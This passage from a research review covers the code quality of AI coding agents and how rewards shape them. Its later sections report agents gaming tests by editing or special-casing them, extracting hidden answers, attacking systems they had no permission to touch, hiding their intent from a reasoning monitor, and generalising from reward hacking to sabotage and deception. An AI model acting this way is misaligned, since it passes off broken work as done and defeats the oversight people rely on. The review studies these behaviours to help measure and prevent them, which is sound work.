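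Developers added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month after adoption, but the increase had disappeared after two months. Analyser warnings and code complexity remained higher, on average 30 per cent and 42 per cent above predicted levels. (The paper's discussion gives 25 per cent for complexity, which conflicts with its results table.) Duplication did not change significantly.

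Much of the increase probably reflects larger codebases, since more code brings more warnings even if each line is as good as before. In a second analysis that tracks each project's monthly size and activity, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to about 9 per cent. This is the better estimate of how much more complex the code had become for its size.

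The same analysis suggests that complexity slows later work. The paper states that doubling complexity cuts the number of lines added in the next month by 64.5 per cent, but the coefficient behind this claim, −0.718 on a logarithmic scale, implies a fall of about 39 per cent. That is still a substantial fall, though lines added are a crude measure of progress.

He and colleagues could not see how much anyone used Cursor after adding the file. The estimated harm was greater in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files also wrote at least 80 per cent of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor caused it. But teams may also adopt an agent because they are about to build something complicated, and matching projects on past activity can't rule that out.

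The study is only indirect evidence about the effect of higher test scores, because projects that adopted Cursor differ from the others in how much of their code an agent wrote, not in how well the agent performs on tests. The results show that agents available in 2024 and 2025 tended to add complexity to code, but not whether models that pass more tests add less.

### Code that works but is insecure

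Security is easier to check than readability, because a researcher can attack the finished program. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* with SusVibes, a set of 186 tasks from real projects. Each task began with a change that had repaired a security flaw in an existing feature. The researchers deleted the feature from the version before the repair and asked an agent to write it again from a description that did not mention security. Older tests check that the feature works, and newer ones, added with the repair, check that the flaw is gone. The researchers kept a task only if the flawed version passed the older tests and failed the newer ones, and the repaired version passed both.

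In one task, for example, the agent has to write a function that verifies passwords. A version that accepts the right password and rejects wrong ones passes the functional tests, but it can still fail the security test if an attacker can exploit how it checks passwords.

The best combination, Claude 4 Sonnet with a program called SWE-agent, produced working code in 57 per cent of tasks, but that code was also secure in only 11.8 per cent of tasks. About four in five of its working solutions were vulnerable. Every task comes from a feature that a human programmer once wrote insecurely, so the original human versions would score 100 per cent for function and 0 per cent for security. The result therefore does not show that four-fifths of all agent-written code is insecure, or that people do better.

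The gap between working and secure code remained in late 2026. On SusVibes, Kadam found that each of the ten strongest models in his comparison had a pass rate 38 to 44 percentage points higher on functional tests than on security tests. The gap for Claude 4 Sonnet had been 45 points. The share of working code that is secure can rise even if the gap barely changes. At a functional pass rate of 57 per cent, a gap of 45 points leaves about a fifth of the working code secure, but at 80 per cent, a gap of 40 points would leave half of it secure. Kadam's finding that security rises with capability is therefore compatible with a large remaining gap.

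Zhao and colleagues tried asking the agent to identify the likely security risks first, and also tried telling it exactly which type of weakness to avoid. Both approaches made the code more secure but lowered the share of working solutions by about 7 points. At least for these agents, paying attention to security seems to have made it harder to get the feature working.

### What do the maintainability scores measure?

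Most of these studies have no direct test of maintainability comparable to checking whether an attack succeeds. They use analyser warnings, complexity and duplication as proxies, which matter only if they predict how hard the code will be to change.

Some measures of code quality have a record of predicting maintenance problems. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026) uses CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that combines the number and severity of structural problems in a file. It cites earlier studies in which files with low scores had more defects and took longer to develop. In another study by Borg and colleagues, language models were less likely to break a program when they reorganised code that already scored well. If that holds more generally, readable code is useful even when only machines will edit it. Borg works for CodeScene, the company that sells the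 score, so independent confirmation would be valuable. Hagatulah and colleagues treat a higher score as an improvement by CodeScene's rules, not as proof that code is easier to maintain in general.

The research Kadam reviewed is less encouraging about other measures. In a meta-analysis of about 24,000 ratings of short pieces of code, cognitive complexity, which gives extra weight to nested logic, predicted how long people took to understand the code and how difficult they found it, but not consistently whether they understood it correctly. A comparison of 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions found that complexity measures added little information beyond the functions' length. An older maintainability index can give a perfect score to an almost empty program.

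Ratings by language models are no more reliable. In one test that Kadam cites, their readability ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. In his own comparison of thirteen models, the main judge was Claude Opus 5.5, which was also one of the models compared. A second judge, from OpenAI, ranked the models similarly (a rank correlation of 0.79), but this does not show that a human maintainer would agree with either judge.

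Orlanski and colleagues tested whether erosion predicts how the next stage of a problem goes. Erosion had almost no correlation with the next stage's pass rate (−0.018) and a correlation of 0.167 with its cost. The number of lines of code correlated more strongly with both (−0.212 and 0.502). So an agent that inherits an eroded program is not noticeably more likely to fail at its next task. The harm may take more than eight stages to appear, or may fall mainly on human readers, whom the experiment did not include.

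## What happens to the rest when one score is pushed harder?

Comparing finished models can't show whether pushing one score harder raises or lowers the rest. Researchers have to vary how hard they push that score in a single model. They have done this both while the model answers, by choosing among its answers or having it revise them, and during training.

### Choosing and revising answers

Kadam tested ten techniques for improving code on four models: Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two sizes of Google's Gemma 4. The techniques included asking for good code in the prompt, planning first, self-criticism, a reviewer, retrieved style guides and three kinds of further training. Kadam compared them at equal budgets of 4, 8 or 16 model calls per task, since a technique can look better than a single answer merely because it uses more computation.

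He used best-of-n sampling as the baseline. With four calls, the model writes four answers, a program discards those that fail the example tests in the task description, and a static analyser picks the one with the lowest weighted count of warnings. The analyser loop instead uses its calls to revise one answer. The model writes the answer, receives up to three warnings and tries again, and the loop keeps a revision only if it passes the example tests and has fewer warnings.

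Each cell below gives the results for a single answer, best-of-4 and the analyser loop, in that order.

| Model | Warnings per 1,000 lines | Judge's rating (1 to 5) | HumanEval+ solved (%) | New contest problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 / 15.3 / 7.8 | 4.30 / 4.73 / 4.53 | 96.4 / 98.1 / 90.2 | 69.8 / 68.0 / 72.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 / 21.8 / 11.3 | 3.55 / 3.92 / 3.75 | 81.3 / 84.9 / 84.9 | 21.9 / 25.3 / 22.7 |
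| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 / 19.2 / 10.2 | 3.74 / 4.48 / 3.94 | 96.1 / 94.0 / 86.1 | 27.7 / 29.1 / 28.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 / 20.7 / 10.8 | 3.96 / 4.27 / 3.84 | 89.2 / 86.4 / 84.1 | 23.0 / 24.1 / 22.3 |

Best-of-4 cut warnings by a quarter or slightly more, and the judge, a language model, rated the chosen code above a single answer for all four models. The loop cut warnings by more than 60 per cent, but the judge rated its code below best-of-4's every time, though still above a single answer for three of the four models.

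The loop left about half as many security warnings as best-of-4, but measures that don't depend on the analyser showed little matching improvement. On benchmarks that test whether code both works and is secure, any gain over best-of-4 was within the margin of error. Two human raters scored the loop's code 0.14 points lower than best-of-4's on a five-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.26. The ratings therefore give no sign that the loop's code was better, though the difference is too small to confirm that it was worse.

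The loop revises a draft while best-of-4 picks among fresh answers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of pushing the score harder. Raising n, the number of answers to choose from, is a cleaner test because only the amount of selection changes. As Kadam drew more samples, the chosen answers had fewer and fewer warnings, but both Gemma models solved fewer HumanEval+ problems.

### Why did correctness fall on old problems and not on new ones?

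HumanEval+ has 164 short exercises with hidden tests. The analyser loop lowered Gemma 4 31B's score on it by 9.94 points, even though the loop kept only revisions that passed the example tests. On 155 contest problems set after 1 July 2026, too late for any of the models to have seen them, no technique changed any model's score by more than the margin of error, about six points.

The HumanEval+ exercises are probably in the models' training data. A model that remembers a correct solution can only do worse by rewriting it, so part of the fall may be specific to old benchmarks. The fall may also come from high starting scores. A model that already solves 96 per cent of the exercises can gain at most 4 points from revision and could lose far more, whereas gpt-oss-120b, which started at 81 per cent, improved. Kadam's data can't separate the two explanations.

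The newer problems are also a weaker test of whether the loop does damage, because a model that solves fewer problems has fewer correct programs to break. Suppose the loop breaks one correct program in ten and repairs none. A model that solves 96 per cent of the problems loses almost ten points, but one that solves 28 per cent loses fewer than three, too small a drop to detect in the contest results. On a third benchmark, LiveCodeBench problems published after Gemma's training data ended, the 31B model solved 69.9 per cent with a single answer and 79.5 per cent with the loop, so any damage there was smaller than the benefit.

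Claude Opus 5.5 did write less correct code on new tasks when it used the analyser loop. Its score on DeepSWE, whose tasks appeared about a month after its training data ended, fell from 75.2 to 66.2 per cent, more than the margin of error. Planning, self-criticism and retrieved advice lowered the score by similar amounts, so the analyser itself may not be the cause. A developer who wants to know how much correctness is lost when an agent writes cleaner-looking programs has to measure it on new tasks of the kind the agent will do.

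### Better structure, new dependencies

Kadam used a loop to reduce warnings of every kind. Hagatulah and colleagues targeted only structure, in a much larger experiment. They gave an agent 24,620 competition programs in C++, Java and Python and asked it to make each one more maintainable without changing its behaviour. The agent refactored every program twice from the same starting point, without seeing the tests. In one run it relied on its own judgment, and in the other it could query CodeScene's analyser, which lists structural problems and computes the CodeHealth score.

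A run counted as a success if the new program compiled, passed all its tests and had a higher CodeHealth score than the original. Access to the analyser raised the success rate by 21 to 26 percentage points, depending on the language. It also led the agent to reorganise the code more often, whereas unguided agents tend to make cosmetic changes such as renaming variables.

The reorganised programs had new coupling problems, meaning their parts depended too heavily on one another. An agent that splits one long function into five shorter ones removes the warning about length, but the five may then have to pass a dozen variables back and forth. Wrong answers also caused a larger share of the failures in guided runs.

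Guidance raised the success rate by up to 34 points for programs that started with a high CodeHealth score, but lowered it for badly structured ones, mainly because more of the new programs failed their tests. The agent was therefore most likely to break the code that most needed reorganising. The break-even score ranged from 4.9 for C++ to 7.1 for Python, though the Python figure is uncertain because only 10 of the 5,000 Python programs scored below 6.

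These results may overstate the benefit of guidance, because the agent could consult the same score that defined success. The guided agent also had different instructions and used three to five times as many tokens, so some of the gain may come from extra work rather than from the metric. Still, in this experiment, improving a structural score made one part of the structure worse.

### What most studies never measured

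Side effects of this kind are easy to miss because few researchers look for them. Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review, 526 measured correctness, but only 70 measured any quality beyond correctness and the one they were trying to improve. A technique for making code more secure could double the code's length or halve its speed, and most papers would not show it.

The evidence on correctness is more plentiful and fairly encouraging. The review records 561 results in which a technique improved its target. Correctness also rose in 257 of them, stayed level in 51, fell in 27, varied between settings in 65 and was not reported in the other 161. These counts are approximate, since a language model helped to extract the data and a second coder disagreed with about a fifth of the entries checked. They probably also make the techniques look better than they are, because researchers are more likely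 to publish a method that improves its target without breaking the code.

Kadam then ran 66 of the published techniques on Gemma 4 31B and compared them with best-of-n sampling. Only one clearly beat it on the quality the technique was designed to improve, and 22 were clearly worse. With 66 comparisons, chance alone would produce about two wins.

The security techniques show most clearly that a score can improve without the quality it is meant to measure. Of the 29 techniques, 23 triggered fewer warnings than best-of-n did in a detector for insecure patterns, but only six produced a larger share of programs that both worked and were secure. The efficiency techniques had a milder version of the same problem. All 22 produced code that ran faster than a single answer on a benchmark that measures clock time, but only nine improved a score based on the number of processor instructions, which varies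 much less between runs.

### Training on tests, on warnings, or on both

Pressure during training can have much larger effects, because it changes what the model writes by default. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. They first tried rewarding a model only for code in which an analyser found no defects. The model learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments, because these contained no defects for the analyser to find.

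They then trained copies of the same model under three different rewards: the share of tests passed, a clean report from the analyser, or a weighted average of the two. Code that would not run earned a penalty. They did this for three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder and three sets of tasks. SafeSQL tests whether models can write database queries that an attacker can't hijack with malicious input, SecCodePLT+ covers 17 types of security weakness, and APPS+ contains ordinary programming problems checked for maintainability. The table gives results for the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters. Each cell shows the percentages of programs that passed the tests, got a clean report from the analyser, and did both.

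| Reward | SafeSQL | SecCodePLT+ | APPS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65 / 88 / 59 | 30 / 39 / 11 | 59 / 16 / 11 |
| Tests only | 87 / 6 / 4 | 78 / 35 / 29 | 67 / 15 / 12 |
| Analyser only | 64 / 100 / 64 | 34 / 84 / 29 | 56 / 94 / 54 |
| Both | 86 / 100 / 86 | 76 / 83 / 62 | 67 / 92 / 62 |

Rewarding the model only for passing tests nearly eliminated secure code on SafeSQL. Before training, 75 of its 85 programs passed the security analysis, and afterwards only 5 did. The smaller models fell to similar levels. The same reward left maintainability almost unchanged on APPS+, and security fell slightly on SecCodePLT+. Rewarding only test results can therefore nearly eliminate another quality or hardly affect it, depending on the task and the quality.

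The last row shows that security did not have to fall. With both rewards, the model passed nearly as many SafeSQL tests as it did with the tests-only reward, and every program passed the analyser's checks. If security and passing tests had competed strongly for limited effort, rewarding both should have forced a compromise. It seems more likely that the model lost its secure coding habits under the tests-only reward because nothing in that reward preserved them.

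Rewarding only the analyser's verdict harmed the 7-billion-parameter model less than the early trial might suggest. Its test results hardly fell on SafeSQL and APPS+, and rose slightly on SecCodePLT+. For the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, the share of APPS+ programs that passed the tests fell from 20 to 4 per cent, even though 99.8 per cent passed the analyser's checks.

However, Yao and colleagues measured quality with the same analyser that supplied the reward. On APPS+ the analyser was MyPy, which checks whether Python code states what type of data each function takes and returns. These type labels are useful, but a model can add them without making the logic easier to follow.

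Kadam tried the same idea on the two Gemma models, rewarding them for passing tests without analyser warnings, and also used independent measures. The trained models' code had about 6.5 fewer warnings per 1,000 lines than best-of-4 output from the untrained models. The judge's scores rose slightly for one model and not for the other, and neither complexity nor security in working code changed measurably. Adding an analyser to the reward thus prevents the empty programs and reduces warnings, but the gain on other measures of quality is small.

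### When rewarding answers improves the reasoning

The clearest evidence that rewarding a measured part can improve an unmeasured one comes from mathematics. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied training that rewards only the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof.

They give a condition under which sound reasoning should nevertheless spread. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that such an attempt reaches the right answer, and β the chance that an attempt with flawed reasoning does. If the group of attempts at a question is large, the average advantage is

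(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning, and
−p(α − β)/σ for flawed reasoning,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α exceeds β, training makes sound reasoning more common. For example, if 40 per cent of attempts are sound, and sound attempts succeed 90 per cent of the time against 30 per cent for flawed ones, their average advantages are about +0.72 and −0.48.

The training results mostly support this. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 mathematics questions and had a smaller language model check the reasoning in each solution several times. Among correct answers, the share with sound reasoning rose steadily from the first training steps. On questions from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a fully trained model also beat the original when both the answer and the reasoning had to be correct, even when each model had 1,024 attempts at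 every question. When only the answer had to be correct, the original model caught up after enough attempts, often by reaching the right answer through flawed reasoning.

But the reasoning improved more slowly than the answers. After 180 training steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those correct answers still came from flawed reasoning. One reason is that the model stops learning from a question once all its attempts give the right answer. Three older benchmarks showed little or no benefit. The evidence covers only one family of models and relies on an 8-billion-parameter checker that can make mistakes.

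The proof does not depend on the meaning of "sound reasoning", so the same condition applies to any property of an attempt. If readable and unreadable programs pass equally often, α equals β and the reward has no average effect on readability. If programs with some property pass less often than others, training makes that property rarer. Before training, developers can check whether well-made attempts pass more often than other attempts at the same task.

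That check may not be enough, as the SafeSQL results show. Before training, 50 of the 7-billion-parameter model's 75 secure programs passed the tests (67 per cent), but only 5 of its 10 insecure ones did (50 per cent). The condition seems to predict that rewarding tests would make secure code more common, and the opposite happened. Ten programs are very few, and the counts combine different tasks, whereas the theorem compares attempts at the same one. But α and β can also change during training. If the model got better at writing insecure queries that pass, an early advantage for secure code could have disappeared. (Yao and colleagues also used a different training algorithm, which compares each attempt with a learned estimate rather than a group average.)

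### Why counting passed tests can mislead

Even within a single test suite, raising one summary of the results can lower another. All-or-nothing scoring gives no credit for partial success, so a developer might prefer to reward the share of tests that pass. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *CodeLift* with Qwen3-30B on repository tasks. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified collapsed, and their last evaluation of that run was at step 50. Training with the all-or-nothing reward continued to work.

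They identify three faults in the share of tests passed. Most tests in a repository check old functions that already work. In a task with 51 such tests and one for the requested repair, an agent that changes nothing scores 51/52, or 98 per cent. An agent that makes the repair but breaks two old functions scores 50/52, or 96 per cent, so the reward trains agents to avoid changes rather than attempt the repair. The reward of Mehta and colleagues avoids this problem because it counts only the tests for the requested change, and only once all the old tests pass.

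Several tests may also check the same function. If forty tests cover one feature and a single test covers another, a patch that delivers only the first feature scores far higher than one that delivers only the second. Most tests are easy. In the training tasks, nearly every patch passed most of them, so solving the hard part of a problem barely changed the score.

CodeLift reweights the tests after each round of attempts. It groups tests that pass and fail on exactly the same patches, and groups patches with identical results. It then weights each group of tests in proportion to the share of patch groups that fail it. Suppose patch A passes everything, patch B passes everything except one hard test, and patch C passes only the old tests. The old tests get a weight of zero because every patch passes them. The tests that only C fails share a weight of one-third, however many there are, and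 the hard test gets two-thirds. The three patches score 1, 1/3 and 0.

The method also scores the code as it stood each time the agent stopped to run its own tests, so useful edits earn credit even if a later mistake spoils them. Training with both parts raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved at the first attempt from 26.0 to 38.3 per cent, compared with 34.6 per cent for the all-or-nothing reward. On the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the share rose from 12.2 to 20.2 per cent with both parts and to 16.5 per cent with the all-or-nothing reward.

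Every reward used the same tests, so the collapse came from how the reward added up their results. This is a gap between two measured quantities, and closing it makes the agent better at passing all the hidden tests. Xu and colleagues' main results do not show whether the code also became easier to read or safer.

### Rewarding speed

Training models to write correct code also does little to change how fast that code runs. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, cite a benchmark on which Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced correct patches 81 per cent of the time but achieved only 4.1 per cent of the speed-up that experts did. They therefore tried adding running time to the reward for competition programs.

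The speed reward had little effect with the original tests, which took less than a tenth of a second on average. The share of programs that were correct and at least as fast as the median human solution improved by at most 5 per cent, and correctness changed by between −1 and +3 per cent. The researchers then built larger tests that made differences in speed easier to measure. With these tests, a simple reward for shorter running time raised that share by 15 per cent but lowered correctness by 2 to 4 per cent. The noisy timings in the original tests had protected correctness by giving the model little speed signal to optimise. The loss in correctness is small and may depend on the set-up, since the paper reports a change of between −0.3 and +1.4 points for a closely related reward.

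The trade-off between speed and correctness could be avoided by rewarding both, as with security on SafeSQL. Chambon and colleagues tried many other rewards, including some that ranked programs against human solutions and some that gave credit for speed only to correct programs. With the best of them, the share of a 32-billion-parameter model's programs that were both correct and at least as fast as the median human solution rose from 30.7 to 50.4 per cent, while the share that were correct at any speed stayed stable.

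### Visible tests and hidden ones

The most direct way to follow correctness during training is to reward a model on tests it can see and check every saved copy on hidden tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) takes a similar approach, training models on a score they can cheat and plotting the true reward alongside it. When the trained models then attempted LeetCode programming problems, up to 14 per cent of the answers that passed the visible tests were cheats. In *SimHack* (2026), training harder by giving a model more attempts at each task could make cheating take hold earlier, probably because a rare trick has more chances to turn up and earn a reward.

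## When do coding agents game the tests instead of solving the problem?

A coding agent has more ways to pass a test dishonestly than a model that only writes a function, because it can run commands, search the project and edit files, usually including the tests. How often agents cheat depends on the task, the instructions and the training.

### Ways to game a test

An agent can special-case the tests, as in the fourth sorting function. It can also edit or delete them, or tamper with the grader (the program that computes the score), as o3 did when it altered the clock. Or it can look up the answer in a hidden file, in a later version of the project, or on the web.

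These methods harm the user in different ways. Special-cased code fails on inputs the tests don't cover. Deleting a test removes protection against later mistakes, even if the current code is correct. A copied answer may be good code, but it doesn't show that the agent could fix a bug nobody has fixed before.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

Gaming is hard to count on ordinary tasks, because someone must read each passing patch and decide whether it solves the problem. Zhong and colleagues avoided this in *ImpossibleBench* by using tasks that an agent can't pass honestly. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, and had Claude Sonnet 4 change the tests to contradict the written description.

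Each task has two versions. In the first, one test has a wrong expected value. For example, the test might require 3 when the correct answer is 2. In the second, two tests require different answers for the same input. The agent has instructions to prioritize the description over the tests, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test is flawed. An agent that follows these instructions scores zero, so an agent that passes any task has violated them.

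To check the altered repository tests, the researchers ran them on the reference patch and on the unrepaired code, and discarded any task that either passed. This left 349 repository tasks. The researchers also altered 103 contest problems, but had no standard solutions to check them with.

GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the repository tasks with one wrong value in the tests and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. On the contradictory tests, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent and o3 passed 49 per cent, while GPT-4.1 rarely cheated. The models averaged 38 per cent.

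The models also cheated in different ways. On the contradictory repository tasks, more than 79 per cent of the passes by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder came from editing the tests, which the instructions explicitly forbade. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including special-casing and code that gives different results for the same input.

Passing an altered test proves that the code breaks the specification, but not that the model intended to cheat. One task was to stop Django's database code from using two outdated setting names, but the altered test required an outdated name to take priority over its replacement. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied the test and justified its code as "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding, but the user gets the wrong behaviour in both cases.

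### Instructions, access and a way out

The rate for a single model can range from almost zero to almost 100 per cent. The table shows GPT-5's results under different conditions.

| Tasks | Conditions | Share passed by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Repository, one wrong value | Strict instructions | 76% |
| Repository, contradictory tests | Looser instructions | 66% |
| Repository, contradictory tests | Strict instructions | 54% |
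| Repository, contradictory tests | Strict instructions and an option to stop | 9% |
| Contest, contradictory tests | Looser instructions | 92% |
| Contest, contradictory tests | Strict instructions | 1% |
| Contest, one wrong value | Strict instructions | 2.9% |

On contest problems, the looser instructions asked the model to implement the function as described and not to modify the tests. The strict instructions added that the model should stop if a test was flawed, and should not change the code just to pass it. The strict instructions nearly eliminated gaming by GPT-5 and cut o3's rate from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. They made no significant difference to how many of the original, solvable contest problems the models solved. On repository tasks, similar changes in wording had much less effect on gaming.

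Letting the agent end the task worked better there. In the main experiment, the agent had a set number of turns, and the program reported each failure and invited another attempt. An agent that followed its instructions and stopped to explain that a test was wrong therefore received another failure message. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the run by asking for human help, GPT-5's gaming rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. For the two OpenAI models, most of the gaming on these tasks seems to have come from a set-up that kept prompting the agent to try again after it had stopped.

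Across the models, allowing several submissions with feedback on failed attempts raised the share of ordinary repository tasks solved from 80 to 83 per cent, but it also raised the rate of gaming on contradictory tests from 33 to 38 per cent.

Hiding the tests reduced gaming to almost nothing, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. When agents could read the tests but not change them, they solved the original tasks about as well as before and could no longer pass by editing the tests. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which gamed the tests mainly by editing them, but agents could still special-case the tests.

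### Are impossible tasks too artificial?

*ImpossibleBench* gives agents contradictory tests, which few users would do deliberately. It measures how a model behaves when honest work can't succeed, so it can't show how often the same model games ordinary tasks it could solve. A model that passes half of the impossible tasks might game almost none of the solvable ones.

There is some evidence that agents game the tests on solvable tasks. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to flag possible cheating in successful runs on the original benchmarks, then read some of the flagged runs. Most of the runs they read involved cheating, by editing tests or special-casing, but this partial check does not give a reliable rate of cheating.

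Real benchmarks also contain tasks that are nearly impossible by accident, such as the Pylint task whose tests require an unmentioned function name. But the agent can't see those tests, so it has no visible contradiction to exploit.

In everyday work, agents can often see the conflicting test. Suppose a shop raises its free-delivery threshold from £40 to £50 and asks an agent to update its website, but an old test still expects free delivery at £40. A correct change will fail that test. The agent could keep the old threshold, add a special case for the test's order, update the test or report the conflict. The shop might want the test updated, but *ImpossibleBench* would count that as a violation because its instructions forbid it. Its violation rates therefore don't transfer directly even to real conflicts between a request and a test.

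Even a few faulty tests can account for most of the gaming. Suppose 5 of every 100 tasks have a visible test that no correct solution can pass, and an agent games half of those tasks but only 1 per cent of the rest. It will game about 3.5 tasks in 100, and 2.5 of them will have faulty tests. Repairing those tests would then prevent more gaming than stopping the agent from gaming the other tasks.

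In other benchmarks, agents can solve the tasks without cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used LiveCodeBench problems in a setting where agents could easily hard-code answers or edit the test files. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models longer tasks with more natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring the answer from information stored near the task. Both are closer to ordinary work than contradictory tests are, though the researchers still designed the opportunities to cheat.

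Benchmark designers also accidentally leave ways to game their tests. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, identified eight recurring flaws from past incidents in which agents gamed a benchmark. They argue that leading models exploit such flaws spontaneously, without having been over-trained on the benchmark.

SWE-bench Pro uses bugs that the original projects fixed long ago, so agents can find the solutions in a project's history or online. In Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Cursor, the company behind the code editor, used an AI agent to audit successful runs on the benchmark. The auditor concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting had retrieved the fix, rather than working it out, in 63 per cent of the tasks it solved. Cursor competes with Anthropic for programmers, and an AI auditor can misjudge a run. But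 the model's score also dropped sharply when Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, and that result doesn't depend on the auditor's judgment.

Looking up a published fix is not obviously misconduct, since programmers do it every day and the resulting patch may be as good as the original. When an agent does this, its score is a less reliable measure of its ability than of the patch's quality.

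### Three time horizons for one model

Gaming can also make a score almost impossible to interpret. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run with the same basic agent program. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows.

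In one task, the model built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Hiding the tests therefore prevents gaming only if the agent can't access them.

METR's estimate depends on how it counts the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
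|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | |

A simplified example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a group of long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if the cheating attempts count as failures, 50 per cent if they are excluded and 70 per cent if they count as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so these tasks would be beyond the model's horizon by the first count, at it by the second and within it by the third.

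Each method has a different weakness. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to get a pass by any means. Excluding the cheating attempts works if they resemble the others, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

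METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. (OpenAI supplied those benchmark results and had the right to approve METR's report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.)

The same difficulty affects any comparison between models. Suppose a model solves 50 per cent of its tasks and games another 10 per cent, for a score of 60 per cent. It may have been able to solve some of the tasks it gamed, so the share it could solve lies somewhere between 50 and 60 per cent. If the next version scores 75 per cent by gaming 25 per cent, the share it could solve lies between 50 and 75 per cent, so it may be no better than the first model or much better. Even if the developer knows which passes were gamed, they have to rerun those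 tasks with the shortcut closed to find out.

### Does gaming appear where honest work is costly?

In the earlier example with four programming tasks, an agent gamed a test when that took less effort than solving the task. *ImpossibleBench* supports part of this prediction, since many models cheated when honest work could not succeed. METR's result also fits the prediction. If excluding cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, the model must have cheated on every attempt at them. But long tasks may also contain more bugs to exploit, so the effort of honest work is not the only possible reason.

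The effort argument may explain a result from *ImpossibleBench* that seems to contradict it. Models cheated more often on the impossible version of a task when the original was easier. The altered tests rule out honest success on every task, so the difficulty of the original can change only how hard the test is to game. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a cheating agent may need more time to understand a difficult task and the code around it. Easy repository tasks would then take less effort to game, and models would game them more often, as the effort argument predicts. On ordinary tasks, greater difficulty could increase the effort needed for both honest work and gaming, and the prediction depends on which increases faster.

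The available tools also matter. Zhong and colleagues found that most models cheated more on contest problems when they had tools for running commands and editing files, even where the tools lowered their scores on the original problems. Having more tools gives a model more ways to cheat. The researchers also suspect that developers mostly train models with such tools, which would make cheating more likely when the tools are present.

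Effort can't explain all the differences between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes an experiment using the hardest tasks in the ExploitGym benchmark. In each task, an agent must exploit a security flaw to obtain a secret piece of text. OpenAI placed a second secret in a nearby system that the agent had no permission to attack. Obtaining it took substantial work, comparable to one of the benchmark's easier tasks.

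At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra never took that shortcut, even though it was available and Astra solved the assigned task honestly in only 1.3 per cent of runs.

That result does not extend to every shortcut. The same system card reports a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in which Astra faced simulated security challenges after earlier attempts had failed. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A model's restraint can therefore depend heavily on how its instructions are worded. However, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it is unclear how far the result applies to real systems.

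Costly honest work therefore makes gaming more tempting, but models differ greatly in how they respond. Much of that difference probably comes from training.

### How training teaches gaming

A faulty test can train a model to cheat. If the test rejects every correct solution, honest attempts all get zero reward. A single attempt that games the test then gets a large positive advantage, as the patch with the lucky function name did in the Pylint example. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers have run into this problem as they rely more on reinforcement learning for complex tasks such as programming.

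A 2025 OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues described a coding agent that learned to defeat its tests during reinforcement learning. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports that a monitor in that study caught gaming far more often when it read the agent's written reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions. But when the researchers also trained the agent to satisfy the monitor, the agent learned to game the monitor too, by hiding its intentions.

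In November 2025, Anthropic reported that gaming tests could lead to other kinds of misconduct. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* explains that the company gave a model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive people about its aims and cooperate with imagined criminals. When asked to help with code for the study, it produced a weaker tool for detecting misconduct.

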